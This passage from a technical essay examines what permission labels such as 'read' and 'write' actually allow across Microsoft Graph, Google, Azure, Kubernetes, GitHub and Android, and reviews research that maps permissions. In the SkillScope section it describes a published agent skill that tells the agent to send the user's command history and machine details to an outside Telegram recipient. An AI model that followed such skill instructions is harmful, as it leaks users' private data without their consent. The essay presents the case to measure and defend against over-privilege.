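The calculation stops when a round adds nothing new, and the footprint of the final set is an estimate of the agent's reach. For DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, F₀ contains one permission, and F₁ contains every delegated permission that the organisation's services offer. The result is an upper bound for these routes because it assumes that people will sign in and that nothing else will stop the agent. Finding G takes the most work because vendor tables have no column for it, so someone has to read the documentation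 and look for operations that create grants, add credentials or change roles.

Microsoft's documentation also marks the least privileged permission for each call, which Xu chose not to use. For deleting a grant on behalf of a work user, Microsoft marks DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All as least privileged and Directory.ReadWrite.All as higher, so these marks distinguish two permissions that Microsoft puts at the same level. For listing grants, Microsoft's *List oauth2PermissionGrants (delegated permission grants)* recommends Directory.Read.All and marks the other two as higher.

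This advice can go wrong when a task involves several calls. An app that followed the recommendation for each call when listing and deleting grants would request both Directory.Read.All and DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All. The second would have been enough, and the first also lets the app read the company's directory. Such cases may be uncommon. When Xu simulated 23,448 multi-step tasks on Google's tables, choosing the narrowest grant at each step led to the smallest grant for the whole task at least 98.8% of the time. Xu didn't run this test on Graph.

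### What Microsoft 365 apps request

The tables show what each permission opens, but not how often apps request it. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) studies the permissions that third-party apps for Microsoft 365 request. Microsoft's Marketplace lists 8,232 apps but does not publish their full permissions, so the researchers created a test organisation and wrote a program that installed apps there and recorded the permissions they received. This worked for 432 apps. They added others from the Teams and SharePoint stores and from their own university. After removing duplicates and unclear cases, they had both a description and a list of permissions for 1,069 apps.

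A person installing an app can face the same problem. Longo and colleagues compared installing the Wikipedia app through Word, Teams and the Marketplace, and found that only Teams showed information about permissions. It is hard to determine what someone could reasonably take a label to allow if they never saw it.

The apps requested between 1 and 32 permissions each. The researchers didn't know which permissions each app needed, so they compared it with apps that had a similar purpose. They used software to sort the apps into 24 topics by description, then used three anomaly detection methods to find unusual sets of permissions within each topic. All three methods flagged the same 139 apps, or 13%.

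This is not an estimate of how many apps are over-privileged, because an app can also stand out for requesting too little, or for using narrow permissions limited to one team, which are safer but rare. If most apps in a topic request too much, none of them will stand out. For example, HubSpot and Applauz, which the study classes as notification tools, request permission to read Teams conversations. A language model that reviewed the permissions labeled this a clear mismatch, but the anomaly detectors flagged neither app because similar requests were common among notification tools.

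The researchers also inspected eight of the flagged apps by hand. They conclude that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify, but their notes on the individual apps support this for only four:

- Vacation Tracker, which manages time off, can change calendar events for every user in the organisation and also requests permission to change mailbox settings.
- Seismic for Outlook, a sales tool, can read the organisation's whole directory.
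- Officely, which books desks, can delete chat messages across the organisation.
- monday.com, which manages projects, requests permission to change how every user proves their identity when logging in.

Of the other four apps, two had narrow permissions that suited their purpose, one had broad permissions that the researchers considered justified, and one seemed to have too few permissions to do its job. Eight apps are too few to estimate a rate, and the researchers did not intend them for that.

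The monday.com permission may also lead to further access, since an app that can change someone's phone number or authenticator settings might be able to log in as that person. The study doesn't test this, and it covers only which permissions apps request, not how they use them. It also treats permissions as names, without calculating their footprints. Combining its list of apps with Microsoft's table would show how many endpoints each app can reach, and the calculation above would identify the apps that could obtain more access.

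### What the tables leave out

Because footprints ignore restrictions on particular resources, Xu's method can keep the broader of two permissions. For example, a caller with Microsoft's Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy permission can manage only the apps it owns. With Application.ReadWrite.All, it can do the same things to any app in the organisation. If both appear in the same rows of the table, Xu's method treats them as identical, and the alphabetical rule for ties would keep Application.ReadWrite.All.

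The account behind a token can also limit what the token allows. According to Google Cloud's jobs.query page, running a BigQuery query requires both an accepted scope and an account with permission to create jobs in the project. The bigquery scope therefore allows direct calls to at most 144 state-changing methods, and to few of them if the account has no edit rights. Someone auditing an agent needs to check its account's roles as well as its scopes.

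Xu argues that adding resource conditions could only make more permissions incomparable, so the measured incomparability is a lower bound. This seems right for comparisons between permissions, but it doesn't carry over so easily to the share of tasks with no unique smallest grant. Once the table includes conditions, a permission may no longer be sufficient for a task because it doesn't cover the file or app involved. If that permission was one of two competing grants, only the other would remain, and the task would then have a unique smallest grant.

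The 30% and 3% figures also describe tasks that nobody asked an agent to perform. The full set of operations on a dataset includes deleting it, but someone who wants a summary of the data needs only a method or two. Xu found slightly more conflicts for random pairs of Google methods than for random sets of five, so short tasks may have a slightly higher conflict rate than the main figure. But there is no public record of which operations deployed agents use and how often, so we can't tell from these rates how often a real agent faces such a choice.

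The tables also change. The older copy of Google's BigQuery file lists three scopes for jobs.query, while the current reference page lists four, including bigquery.readonly. Xu recorded the retrieval date and a hash of each Google file, which anyone would need to reproduce the counts.

Most services don't publish such a table. Many describe their operations in OpenAPI, a common format for documenting web APIs, which has a field called "security". Xu generated 1,500 tasks from 1,263 of these descriptions in a public collection called APIs.guru, and every task had a unique smallest grant. This doesn't show that those services have better permissions, because the security field mostly records how a caller authenticates, such as with an API key, and not what the caller may do afterwards. If every operation lists the same kind of key, the calculated footprint of any key is the entire service,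 even if the service's code restricts that key to reading.

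## Recovering the permission map from code

If a vendor publishes no reliable table of what each permission allows, an analyst has to work it out from the software. Researchers have done this most often for Android. An Android app declares the permissions it wants, such as CAMERA or READ_CONTACTS, in a file called the manifest. Android offers apps thousands of methods, some of which check whether the calling app holds a particular permission before doing anything else. A *permission map* records which methods check for which permissions. An analyst can list the methods an app calls, use the map to look up the permissions they need, and compare these with the manifest.

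Android's documentation has never included a complete permission map. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) found that the documentation for Android 2.2 gave permission requirements for 78 methods. Their tests found permission checks in 1,259 methods, and six of the 78 documented entries didn't match what the system did. One entry named a permission that doesn't exist, which five of 900 apps had requested.

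### Calling every method

Android's source code is public, and most of its permission checks go through one mechanism. Felt and colleagues changed that mechanism to log every check, then tried to call every method and see what appeared in the log.

The hard part of running each method is supplying valid arguments. For example, a method that needs a Wi-Fi manager object can't run until another call has produced one. The researchers used Randoop, a program that tries methods at random and keeps whatever they return as possible arguments for later calls. Randoop successfully ran 60% of the 16,732 methods. They then wrote a second test generator whose output a person could edit when a method needed particular values or had to follow another method. This raised coverage to 85%.

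The log can match a permission check to the wrong call, because a slow call may trigger its check after the next call has started. So the researchers reran each test with and without the permission. If a call succeeds with the permission and fails with a security error when it is removed, the map entry is correct.

The tests also turned up permissions that allow less than their names suggest. Of Android's 134 permissions, 15 guarded nothing in the standard system. One was BRICK, which people often cited as especially dangerous, but the only code that used it could never run.

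Felt and colleagues then built Stowaway, a tool that finds the calls in an app's compiled code and looks them up in the map. It flagged 323 of 900 apps (35.8%) as over-privileged. Some apps build a method's name at run time and use it to call the method, which can hide the call from this kind of analysis. Among the 795 apps without that problem, the share was 32.7%.

In a separate sample of 40 apps that the researchers reviewed by hand, Stowaway had flagged 42 permissions in 18 apps as unneeded, but three were needed. The researchers applied this 7% error rate to the 32.7% and estimated that 30.4% of apps were truly over-privileged. The 7% rate is for permissions, though, and only one of the 18 apps was wrongly flagged. Using the rate for apps would give 30.9%, a small difference. More importantly, all three errors came from gaps in the map. In two cases, the app ran a command-line program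 that triggered a permission check, but the tests had covered methods but not commands.

More than half of the over-privileged apps had only one extra permission, and many of the mistakes were understandable. Of the apps that requested CAMERA without needing it, 81% used the phone's own camera app to take the picture. Only the camera app needs the permission for this. In Miller's terms, the other apps requested a permission when they already had the authority.

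### Tracing calls back from the checks

Hand-edited tests have to be redone for every new version of Android, and they can't show anything about code they don't reach. *PScout* (Au, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) works from the source code instead. The tool finds every place where the system checks a permission, then builds a *call graph*, a record of which functions can call which others. It follows the graph backwards from each check to the methods that an app can call, and adds each of these methods to the map with the permission being checked.

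*Static Analysis for Extracting Permission Checks of a Large Scale Framework* (Bartel, Klein and colleagues, 2014) reports that standard tools fail "miserably" at building a usable call graph for Android. Apps reach most system services by sending requests through a shared messaging layer, so a crude graph connects every request to every service. Services also sometimes call each other under their own identity, much as an MCP server uses its own credential for a database. A permission check made during such a call applies to the calling service, not the app, so an analysis that misses the change of identity will list permissions the app doesn't need.

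For Android 2.2, PScout found 17,218 method-permission pairs, nearly fourteen times as many as the earlier map contained. Au and colleagues applied both maps to the same 1,260 apps. The older map flagged 564 apps (44.8%) and the new one flagged 543 (43.1%). The rates are close because nearly all the extra entries concern undocumented methods, which only 53 of the apps used. A map can therefore lack most of its entries and still give almost the same rate if apps rarely call the missing methods.

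Tracing can follow paths that can never run. Au and colleagues point out that no correct map exists to compare against, so they looked at the 292 pairs that their apps exercised and estimated that at most 20 (7%) were wrong.

### Thirty-two thousand entries or one thousand

*On Demystifying the Android Application Framework* (Backes, Bugiel and colleagues, 2016) gave reasons to doubt the size of PScout's map. Its tool, Axplorer, traces forward from the methods that apps can call. Axplorer found 1,012 pairs for Android 4.1.1, compared with 32,304 in PScout's published map, even though Axplorer also counted permissions reserved for the system's own apps.

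Much of this difference comes from how PScout counted methods. Android creates several helper classes for each service, and PScout could count the same method up to five times, once in each class. It also included internal methods that no app can reach. The same repeated counting probably inflated the count of 17,218 pairs for Android 2.2.

The maps also differ on which permissions individual methods need. Parts of Android send each other messages with a code number, and the receiver does something different for each code. If an analysis can't determine the code, it has to count the permissions for every branch the receiver might run. PScout's map lists 58 documented methods as needing three or more permissions, while Axplorer's lists four. Backes and colleagues checked all of these by hand and found that none needed more than three, although PScout had listed more than five for some.

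### One method, different permissions

Neither tool took account of a method's arguments. Aafer, Tao and colleagues, in *Precise Android API Protection Mapping* (2018), show why this matters with a method called listen, which an app uses to hear about changes in the phone's state. One argument specifies which changes the app wants to hear about. These are some of the checks in Android's code:

| What the app asks to hear about | Permission it needs |
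|---|---|
| Location, from the mobile network | ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION |
| State of the data connection | READ_PHONE_STATE or READ_PRIVILEGED_PHONE_STATE |
| Precise state of calls | READ_PRECISE_PHONE_STATE |
| Raw events from the manufacturer's own code | READ_PRIVILEGED_PHONE_STATE |

Axplorer's map lists all four permissions as requirements for listen. A developer who trusted it would request four permissions to learn the phone's rough location, when one is enough. The correct entry is a condition on the argument. If E is the set of changes the app asks about and P is the set of permissions it holds, the first two rows become:

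$$(\text{location} \in E \Rightarrow \text{COARSE} \in P) \land (\text{data} \in E \Rightarrow \text{PHONE} \in P \lor \text{PRIVILEGED} \in P)$$

Aafer and colleagues built a tool, ARCADE, that derives such formulas by tracking the conditions on the code path to each check. A solver then finds the weakest permissions that satisfy the formula for a particular call. In standard versions of Android, about 41% of protected methods had conditional checks. Some conditions concern the caller. For example, an app needs a permission to change another app's network policy but not its own.

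They then used both maps to check 12,043 apps that phone manufacturers had preinstalled. They found an average of 8.3 unneeded permissions per app with ARCADE's map and 5.7 with Axplorer's. Both checks covered the same apps, so the difference came entirely from the maps. When Aafer and colleagues reviewed 120 apps by hand, they confirmed the findings in 112 and couldn't settle the other eight.

### Checks that the maps never saw

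The three tracing tools above concentrate on Android's Java code, but the parts that deal with hardware are often in C++. For example, an app opens the camera by calling openCamera, but the check for the CAMERA permission is in the C++ camera service, not in the method's Java code. A map built from the Java code alone would wrongly show that an app can open the camera without permission.

*NATIDROID* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that follows calls from the Java code into the C++ libraries. Across four versions of Android, the tool found between 449 and 464 methods with checks that ARCADE and Axplorer had missed. In a test on 9,475 apps from Google Play, using either of the older maps meant that about 71% of the apps had at least one permission wrongly marked as unneeded.

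ARCADE's map showed an average of 6.88 unneeded permissions per app, or about 65,000 in total. Of those findings, 8,063 (roughly 12%) were false, and correcting them lowered the average only to 6.03. The false findings were spread thinly over many apps, so they don't show that 71% of the apps were free of over-privilege, although the paper's introduction can give that impression.

Most of the false findings (6,661) concerned the INTERNET permission. The method setDataSource, which sets what a media player plays, checks for INTERNET in the C++ code, and only if it is given a web address.

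Some errors may remain even in the corrected figures. According to Felt and colleagues, Android's kernel, the innermost part of the system, enforces INTERNET when an app opens a network connection. The kernel is below the libraries that NatiDroid analyses. Li and colleagues reviewed 100 apps by hand and judged 95 of them correctly flagged, but they compared each app with the conditions in the map. This can't reveal a check that the map lacks. For the other five apps, they removed the permissions and ran the apps, which still worked.

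Maps go out of date too, since even a minor code change can add a permission requirement to an existing method. Dawoud and Bugiel (2021), in *Bringing Balance to the Force*, returned to observing the running system and wrote that nobody had yet solved the mapping problem satisfactorily. Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur (2026), in *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges*, survey research up to 2022 and describe the existing maps as limited or obsolete.

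### From a wrong map to a wrong rate

For a given app, Bartel and colleagues let D be the permissions it declares, R the permissions it really requires and I the permissions an analysis infers from the map. The true excess is D \ R, the permissions in D that aren't in R, but a study can only measure D \ I.

Suppose an app declares CAMERA, ACCESS_COARSE_LOCATION and READ_PHONE_STATE. It takes photos with openCamera, and it calls listen only to learn the phone's location. It needs the first two permissions, so only READ_PHONE_STATE is unneeded. A map like Axplorer's has no check for openCamera and lists READ_PHONE_STATE as a requirement for listen. A study using such a map would correctly count one unneeded permission, but would identify it as CAMERA instead of READ_PHONE_STATE.

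Missing checks therefore push the measured rate up, while checks that the map wrongly adds push it down. The published rates vary enormously:

| Measured by | Map | Apps | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt and colleagues | Stowaway | 795 from the Android Market | 32.7% |
| Au and colleagues | Stowaway | 1,260 from the Android Market | 44.8% |
| Au and colleagues | PScout | The same 1,260 | 43.1% |
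| Bartel and colleagues | Their own | 1,421 | 9% |
| Aafer and colleagues | ARCADE | 12,043 installed by manufacturers | 61.5% |
| Li and colleagues | ARCADE | Over 10,000, mostly from Google Play | 95.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Axplorer | The same apps | 95.5% |

Differences between the maps don't explain all of the variation in these figures. Stowaway's map gave 33% for one collection of apps and 45% for another, and the later studies covered newer apps on newer versions of Android. The table therefore isn't evidence of a trend from 33% in 2011 to 96% in 2021.

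The last two rows also show that the share of flagged apps is a coarse measure, because one unneeded permission is enough to flag an app. The two maps disagree about hundreds of methods but gave almost the same share. The average number of unneeded permissions differs much more, at 6.88 for ARCADE and 4.36 for Axplorer on the Google Play apps.

A careful study would name its map and the Android version it describes, and list the kinds of check the map omits. It would apply a second map to the same apps, as Au and colleagues did, and report both results. It would also break the findings down by permission. If thousands of apps appeared to request internet access for no reason, readers would then suspect an error in the map before blaming the developers.

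The best way to check a finding that an app doesn't need a permission is to remove the permission and run the app. Bartel and colleagues did this in a small study of apps that declared CAMERA, and found that 7 of 82 didn't use it. Au and colleagues automated the test by cutting each flagged app's permissions down to PScout's list and having a program press the app's buttons. They saw no permission errors. But the program reached more than about 70% of the screen elements and system calls in only half of the apps, and it ran on a version of Android without phone calls, text messages or GPS. An app could therefore run without errors in this test and still need a permission that had been removed.

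### What carries over to agents

The first method also works fairly well for an online service that uses scopes. An analyst can take a token with a single scope, call every operation and record which calls the service refuses. Unlike with Android, the analyst can't change the service to log its own checks, and has to infer them from the refusals. If a scope allows deletion, testing it will delete something, so the analyst needs a test account with disposable data. Tracing the source code is usually impossible because most vendors keep it private.

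The permission map is harder to recover for tools that run on the user's own computer. Android runs each app under a separate identity with few rights of its own. Each service's programmers have to remember to add permission checks, but most checks use the same mechanism, and each has a named permission attached. A local tool that runs with the user's full rights may face no such checks, in which case there is no map to recover. Such a tool has far more permissions than almost any task needs, so counting the excess wouldn't distinguish a careful tool from a reckless one. It is more useful to compare what the tool does with what the user asked for.

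*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, and often scripts, that teach an agent to do a particular job. One real skill, deep-work, records and charts periods of concentrated work. It also tells the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on Telegram, and to collect the user's command history and details about the computer so they can be sent too. Someone who asks to see last week's chart would not want the agent to do either.

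SkillScope combines the skill's instructions and code into a graph of actions. A language model picks out the actions that may go beyond the skill's stated purpose. SkillScope follows the graph paths that lead to each of these actions and has a model write user requests that would trigger it. It then runs the skill twice on each request, once normally and once without the suspect action. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still did what the user wanted. An action counts as over-privileged if the user didn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it.

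Wu and colleagues ran this on 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. It identified suspect actions in 8,328 and confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total. That rate isn't comparable with the Android rates, which count permissions that apps hold, whether or not they use them. It also doesn't show how often users run into the problem, since one invented request is enough for a skill to count.

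The judging model replaces the map, and its errors affect the rate in the same way. In a test on 200 skills that people had labelled, half of them over-privileged, SkillScope achieved an F1 score of 94.53%. F1 combines the share of over-privileged skills found with the share of findings that are right. If the score covers all 200 skills, it corresponds to finding 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagging 6 of the 100 harmless ones. Most skills in a marketplace are harmless, so wrong flags would make up a larger share of the findings there. At the same error rates, about 3,900 of the 6,590 findings would be false alarms, and the true share of over-privileged skills would be about 4%. Six errors are too few to estimate the rate of wrong flags reliably, and the harmless skills in the test may have been harder to judge than most.

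## Comparing what "read" and "write" allow in different services

Each vendor table or permission map describes only one service. An agent that uses a mailbox, a code repository and a cloud account has permissions in all three, and the operations those permissions allow don't overlap. Comparing the number of operations wouldn't help much, because each vendor divides its interface into operations differently. To compare "read" in one service with "read" in another, an analyst has to describe operations by their effects.

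The analyst first lists the operations that each label covers, then asks of each one whether it can change data, delete anything, reach other people, spend money, reveal secrets such as passwords, or change who may do what. If e(o) is the set of these effects that operation o can have, and M(s) is again the set of operations under permission s, the effects of the whole permission are:

$$E(s) = \bigcup_{o \in M(s)} e(o)$$

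In the imaginary calendar service, calendar.write has four of the six effects: it can change events, delete them, reach other people through invitations, and change who may see a calendar by sharing it. calendar.read, which lists and opens events, has none of the six unless an event's notes contain a meeting password.

A single operation is enough to add an effect to E(s), however many operations the label covers. The method therefore works well for finding unexpected effects but poorly for ranking permissions by size. Analysts should record which operation produced each effect so that readers can judge how much the effect matters.

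It can be hard to list the operations a permission allows. *Know exactly what you are granting*, a website rebuilt twice a day from Microsoft's documentation, maps 1,134 Microsoft Graph permissions to 13,320 API paths. But according to the site, no methods have been published for *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, which covers shared mailboxes, so an analyst would have to work from its two-sentence description.

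### Safe requests on the web

Many services base their definition of "read" on HTTP verbs, which the standard calls methods. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding et al., 2022), the current standard, defines GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE as safe. Reasonable use of these methods shouldn't cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden. But safety depends only on what the client requests, so the server may still do more than the client requested.

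The standard counts a request as safe even if the server logs it, as most servers do, and the log eventually fills the disk and crashes the server. It also counts following an advertisement as safe, although this often charges the advertiser. A safe request can thus change data and spend money. By the same reasoning, a mail service may mark a message as read when someone opens it, because the person asked only for the message. This definition would also allow query_user_profile to update a timestamp, although that update disqualifies the tool from MCP's read-only hint.

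The standard is stricter when the web address itself selects the action. Fielding and colleagues give the example of content editing software that uses addresses such as "page?do=delete". If the action is unsafe, the site's owner must block it for requests that use safe methods. Otherwise, programs that fetch every link they find, such as search engine indexers, will trigger it.

### Google Web Accelerator

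In 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program meant to speed up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. In *Google Web Accelerator*, Jason Fried (2005) wrote that several users of Backpack, a web application run by the software company 37signals, had reported that their pages were "disappearing". The company concluded that the accelerator was following every link on the page, including those labelled "delete this".

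Backpack's links had JavaScript confirmation boxes, but the accelerator ignored JavaScript. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, noted that the accelerator was also loading links inside password-protected applications. It ran on the user's own computer, so it could load the same pages as the user, including their delete links.

The 158 comments under Fried's post include conflicting evidence. One person tested the accelerator and found that it fetched only pages marked for prefetching. Another tried it on administration pages with delete links and lost nothing. A third reported losing important sales leads from a company database. Fried's explanation is still the most convincing because 37signals could examine its own service, but the accelerator evidently didn't behave the same way on every site.

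Most of the argument was about who was at fault. One commenter, Ryan Tomayko, blamed the sites, since the standard required GET requests to be safe. David Heinemeier Hansson replied that the standard then in force said only that GET "SHOULD NOT" do more than retrieve. That allowed exceptions for good reasons, and many developers had thought a login page was reason enough. Bicking, in *Breaking the Web We Have*, also argued that "shouldn't" doesn't mean "can't". Another commenter pointed out that Google's own Blogger service deleted comments through an ordinary link.

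The 2022 text would settle most of that dispute, because it requires the owner to block such actions. A site that deletes pages through a plain link now clearly violates it. But nothing in HTTP stops a developer from building such a site, and an agent that explores by opening links relies on the developer not to have done so, just as the accelerator did.

### Does "read" include secrets?

Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, has more than 400 built-in roles. Microsoft's description of one of them, Reader, is "View all resources, but does not allow you to make any changes." The role's definition is a single pattern, `*/read`, which covers every operation whose name ends in "/read". Token Security's *Azure's Role Roulette* (2025) counted 9,618 such operations.

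The pattern doesn't cover the contents of stored files or of key vaults, where customers are supposed to keep passwords. But it covers the source code and settings of scripts and web applications, where developers often leave them. The description of Reader seems accurate about changes, but someone who gave the role to an auditor might not realise that the auditor could collect working credentials.

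Token Security found the same pattern in ten roles that Microsoft named after particular services, four of which have "Reader" in their names. Managed Applications Reader, for example, had the description "Lets you read resources in a managed app and request JIT access." ("JIT" access is temporary access on request.) But it let the holder read resources of every kind. App Compliance Automation Reader contained only `*/read`, so it granted the same permissions as the general Reader role despite its narrower name.

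Azure tries to keep secrets from people with read-only access by using HTTP methods. In Token Security's tests, an account with only read permissions could send GET requests but not POST requests. Calls that return keys therefore use POST, even when the caller has nothing to send. One developer apparently missed this convention. The call that returned the shared key for a VPN connection, an encrypted link between two networks, used GET, so anyone with read access could fetch the key. Microsoft rated this flaw "Important" and fixed it by requiring a separate permission. It rated the issue with the ten roles as low severity, left the roles unchanged and added a sentence to their documentation.

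Other researchers have found similar gaps. NetSPI's *Elevating Privileges with Azure Site Recovery Services* reports that users with either the Reader or Log Analytics Reader role could view an access token for a far more powerful account. In *Read-Only Is a Lie*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) describe a read-only role in Microsoft's identity service that let users fetch a live credential. Fetching it replaced the old one, so the "read" also changed something.

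A request's HTTP method is therefore weak evidence of what the request does. A POST request in Azure may be a read that Microsoft considers sensitive, and in Google's interfaces it may be a read that needs a long list of search terms. The second use of POST may become less common. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) proposed a safe method for reads that have to send detailed instructions, and http.dev's *HTTP Methods* now lists it as a published standard. If Google moved its searches to QUERY, counts like Xu's 61 state-changing methods under cloud-platform.read-only would involve less guesswork.

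### A "get" that could run commands

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across many machines, or nodes. Each program runs in its own isolated environment, called a container. The kubelet, a component on every node, provides performance figures, logs and other information on request. It can also run commands inside the node's containers.

A Kubernetes permission pairs a verb, such as "get" or "create", with a resource. For years, nearly all of the kubelet's functions shared one resource, nodes/proxy. Administrators routinely gave monitoring tools "get" on nodes/proxy so the tools could collect performance figures. Kubernetes (2026) acknowledges that this supposedly read-only permission also let them run commands in any container on the nodes they could reach. This was possible because the kubelet chose which verb to check from the HTTP method of the opening request, and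 a connection that later carries commands can open with a GET.

Someone who can run commands in a container can do roughly what the program in it can do, which could include all six effects, depending on the program. Helton, who reported the problem, lists 69 affected Helm charts, which are ready-made packages for installing software on Kubernetes. The project closed the report, saying the permission was working as intended.

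### What "write" adds

In Microsoft Graph, permission to write mail doesn't include permission to send it. The descriptions of *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* and *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite* both cover creating, reading, updating and deleting messages but exclude sending, which needs a separate permission, Mail.Send. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, a server that connects agents to Outlook, uses this division by requesting Mail.ReadWrite but not Mail.Send, so an agent can prepare a draft but a person has to send it.

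Microsoft requires a separate permission to send mail, but Calendars.ReadWrite is enough to make the server email invitations. Someone who learned what "ReadWrite" means from the mail permissions would guess wrong about the calendar.

Graph's permissions also differ in how they handle deletion. The mail permissions cover deletion along with other changes, but Teams has a separate permission for deleting channels, Channel.Delete.All, which Microsoft gives as an example of a highly privileged permission that only an administrator can approve. A user can approve Mail.ReadWrite.Shared, which allows deleting messages, but only an administrator can approve Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite, which explicitly covers altering messages that are no longer drafts. Microsoft seems to regard changing a received message as more serious than deleting it. That is defensible, because an altered message can mislead whoever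 reads it next, but few people would guess the distinction from the word "write".

Sometimes "write" includes control over who has access. Azure's Key Vault stores passwords and encryption keys, and the Key Vault Contributor role lets holders manage vaults. Datadog's *Escalating privileges to read secrets with Azure Key Vault access policies* found that, in vaults using access policies, holders could give themselves permission to read the contents. Microsoft replied that this was "not a vulnerability", because managing those policies is part of the role. It then clarified the documentation and recommended a different permission system for vaults.

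GitHub's newer access tokens separate administering a repository from editing its code. *Fine-grained repository permissions*, an independent guide, lists 36 permissions for a repository, most of them available as either read or read and write. One of them, Administration, covers the repository's settings, who has access, whether the public can see it, and transferring or deleting it. An agent can therefore edit code without being able to make the repository public or delete it. GitLab names its basic code permissions "Download" and "Push" instead of "read" and "write". According to its *Fine-grained permissions for Git and other operations*, a token needs the first to copy a repository and the second to send changes to it. Programmers already use "push" in this sense, so they have less to guess about what the permission allows.

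Permission to "write" doesn't always include permission to "read". Unique notes that Mail.ReadWrite covers everything in Mail.Read. But GitHub's Workflows permission is write-only. In Google Analytics, Xu found that analytics.edit authorises 148 methods and analytics.readonly authorises 73, but neither set contains the other. If a developer replaced the read-only scope with the edit scope, the program could make changes but would lose access to some of what it could read before.

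The table below applies five of the six questions to labels from four services. It leaves out the question about spending because none of the descriptions mentions spending. One of the labels, Graph's *Mail.ReadBasic*, is narrower than an ordinary "read" because it excludes message bodies and attachments.

| Label | Changes data | Deletes | Reaches other people | Reveals secrets | Changes permissions |
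|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph: Mail.ReadBasic | No | No | No | Perhaps, in subject lines | No |
| Graph: Mail.ReadWrite.Shared | Yes | Yes | Can't send, but can change shared mailboxes | Any that are in the mail | Not stated |
| Azure: Reader | No | No | No | Yes, in code and settings | No |
| Azure: Key Vault Contributor | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, after granting itself access | Yes |
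| Kubernetes: get on nodes/proxy | Yes, by running commands | Yes, by running commands | Depends on the container | Depends on the container | Depends on the container |
| GitHub: Administration | Yes | Yes, whole repositories | Can make a repository public | Not stated | Yes |

The Kubernetes permission has the mildest verb in the table but may allow the most. An administrator who ranked these permissions by name would put it near the bottom, below the mail permission that doesn't allow sending messages.

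Some of the answers are more reliable than others. The Kubernetes row is based on a demonstration that the Kubernetes project acknowledges. The "no" answers for Azure's Reader role are based on Microsoft's description, and a single exception among the 9,618 operations would disprove them. Several rows were included because a researcher found something surprising, so the table is a poor guide to how often labels mislead.

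### Why the labels differ

Some broad permissions survive because removing them would break software that depends on them. Kubernetes now has narrower alternatives to nodes/proxy, such as nodes/metrics for performance figures and nodes/pods for lists of running programs. These became permanent in April 2026, although developers had understood the problem for years. For several kinds of request, the kubelet checks the narrow permission first, then nodes/proxy if that fails. Existing tools keep working as a result, but they also keep their broad access until someone rewrites their roles.

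Similarly, some GitHub permissions allow more than an app needs. Avisi Apps' *Github access token scopes* explains that the company's product, which displays code on Confluence pages, only needs to read the code. The only older GitHub scope that allows this is "repo", which also allows changes, so the company has to ask for more access than it wants. Newer tokens can be read-only, but GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* says some features still work only with the older kind, which it describes as less secure. For example, outside collaborators need an older token to reach an organisation's repositories.

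In both cases the vendor has already divided the permission. The remaining gap comes from the old grants and will probably remain for years after the engineering work is finished.

A second cause is that vendors tend to organise permissions around the kinds of data they store. Longo and colleagues describe the usual pattern of a Graph permission as a resource, an operation and an optional limit. User.Read lets an app read the profile of the person who signed in, while User.Read.All extends this to everyone in the organisation. Developers can see from this pattern which data an app can use, but not what happens as a result. Calendars.ReadWrite is a reasonable name for permission to edit calendars, and the invitation emails are a consequence of how calendars work. If permissions were organised by effect, Mail.Send might have covered those emails too.

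Finer permissions are also harder to approve and manage. Token Security concedes that Azure's general roles are easier to use than its service-specific ones, because administrators have fewer assignments to track. If a consent screen listed all 36 of GitHub's repository permissions, a careful user could learn exactly what an agent was able to do, but many users would approve the list without reading it. People who already approve nearly every prompt may not become more selective when the prompts get longer.

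This gives vendors a legitimate reason to bundle permissions, but it doesn't justify every bundle. Reading performance figures and running commands have little to do with each other, and in monitoring tools, separating them took one or two extra words in a role definition. Bundling makes more sense for creating and changing calendar events, since most people who allow one will want the other.

### If the documentation is precise

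A vendor could reply, with some justification, that the labels aren't really inconsistent, because its documentation defines each one exactly and nobody promised that "write" would mean the same thing everywhere. GitHub's reference page for each API endpoint lists the permissions an app needs, including cases where it needs several at once or any one of several. A developer building only for GitHub can look these up and doesn't need to know what "read" covers in Azure. A universal vocabulary would also be hard to design, because a label that treated deleting a draft and deleting a customer database the same way wouldn't be much help.

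Reading the documentation helps less with the Azure roles, because the documentation was inconsistent. The definition of Managed Applications Reader included `*/read`, but its description mentioned only managed applications. Microsoft added a clarification after Token Security reported the problem. An administrator who had read the description the year before would have misunderstood what the role allowed.

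Precise documentation also doesn't help people who see no reason to open it, and few people look up a word as familiar as "read". An administrator who has approved read-only access in several services without trouble will probably approve it in the next. If that service is Kubernetes and the resource is nodes/proxy, the familiar word makes the mistake likely. "Download" and "Push" at least describe what the caller does, and an unfamiliar name might have prompted the administrator to check.

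Microsoft's Reader role allows every operation that matches `*/read`. This rule is precise, since anyone can tell whether an operation's name ends in "/read", but it also covers operations that Microsoft hasn't written yet. When Microsoft adds one, everyone who holds the role can use it, even if their administrator checked the full list of operations when granting the role.

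## Finding out what a tool changes by running it

Names, vendor tables and HTTP methods are indirect evidence of what an operation does. An analyst with a test copy of the service can run the operation and see what it changes with the state-diff method. They put the copy in a known state, snapshot everything in it, make one call, take a second snapshot and compare the two.

Suppose a test copy of a customer database holds three users, and the analyst calls query_user_profile for user 4417. If the tool only reads, snapshots taken before and after the call are identical. If it also updates last_access, one field in one record differs. If it deletes the record and returns "ok", the second snapshot has only two users. The analyst can see these changes without the source code or an accurate description of the tool.

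Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, sort the differences into records added, records deleted and records modified. A modified record keeps its identifier but has new contents:

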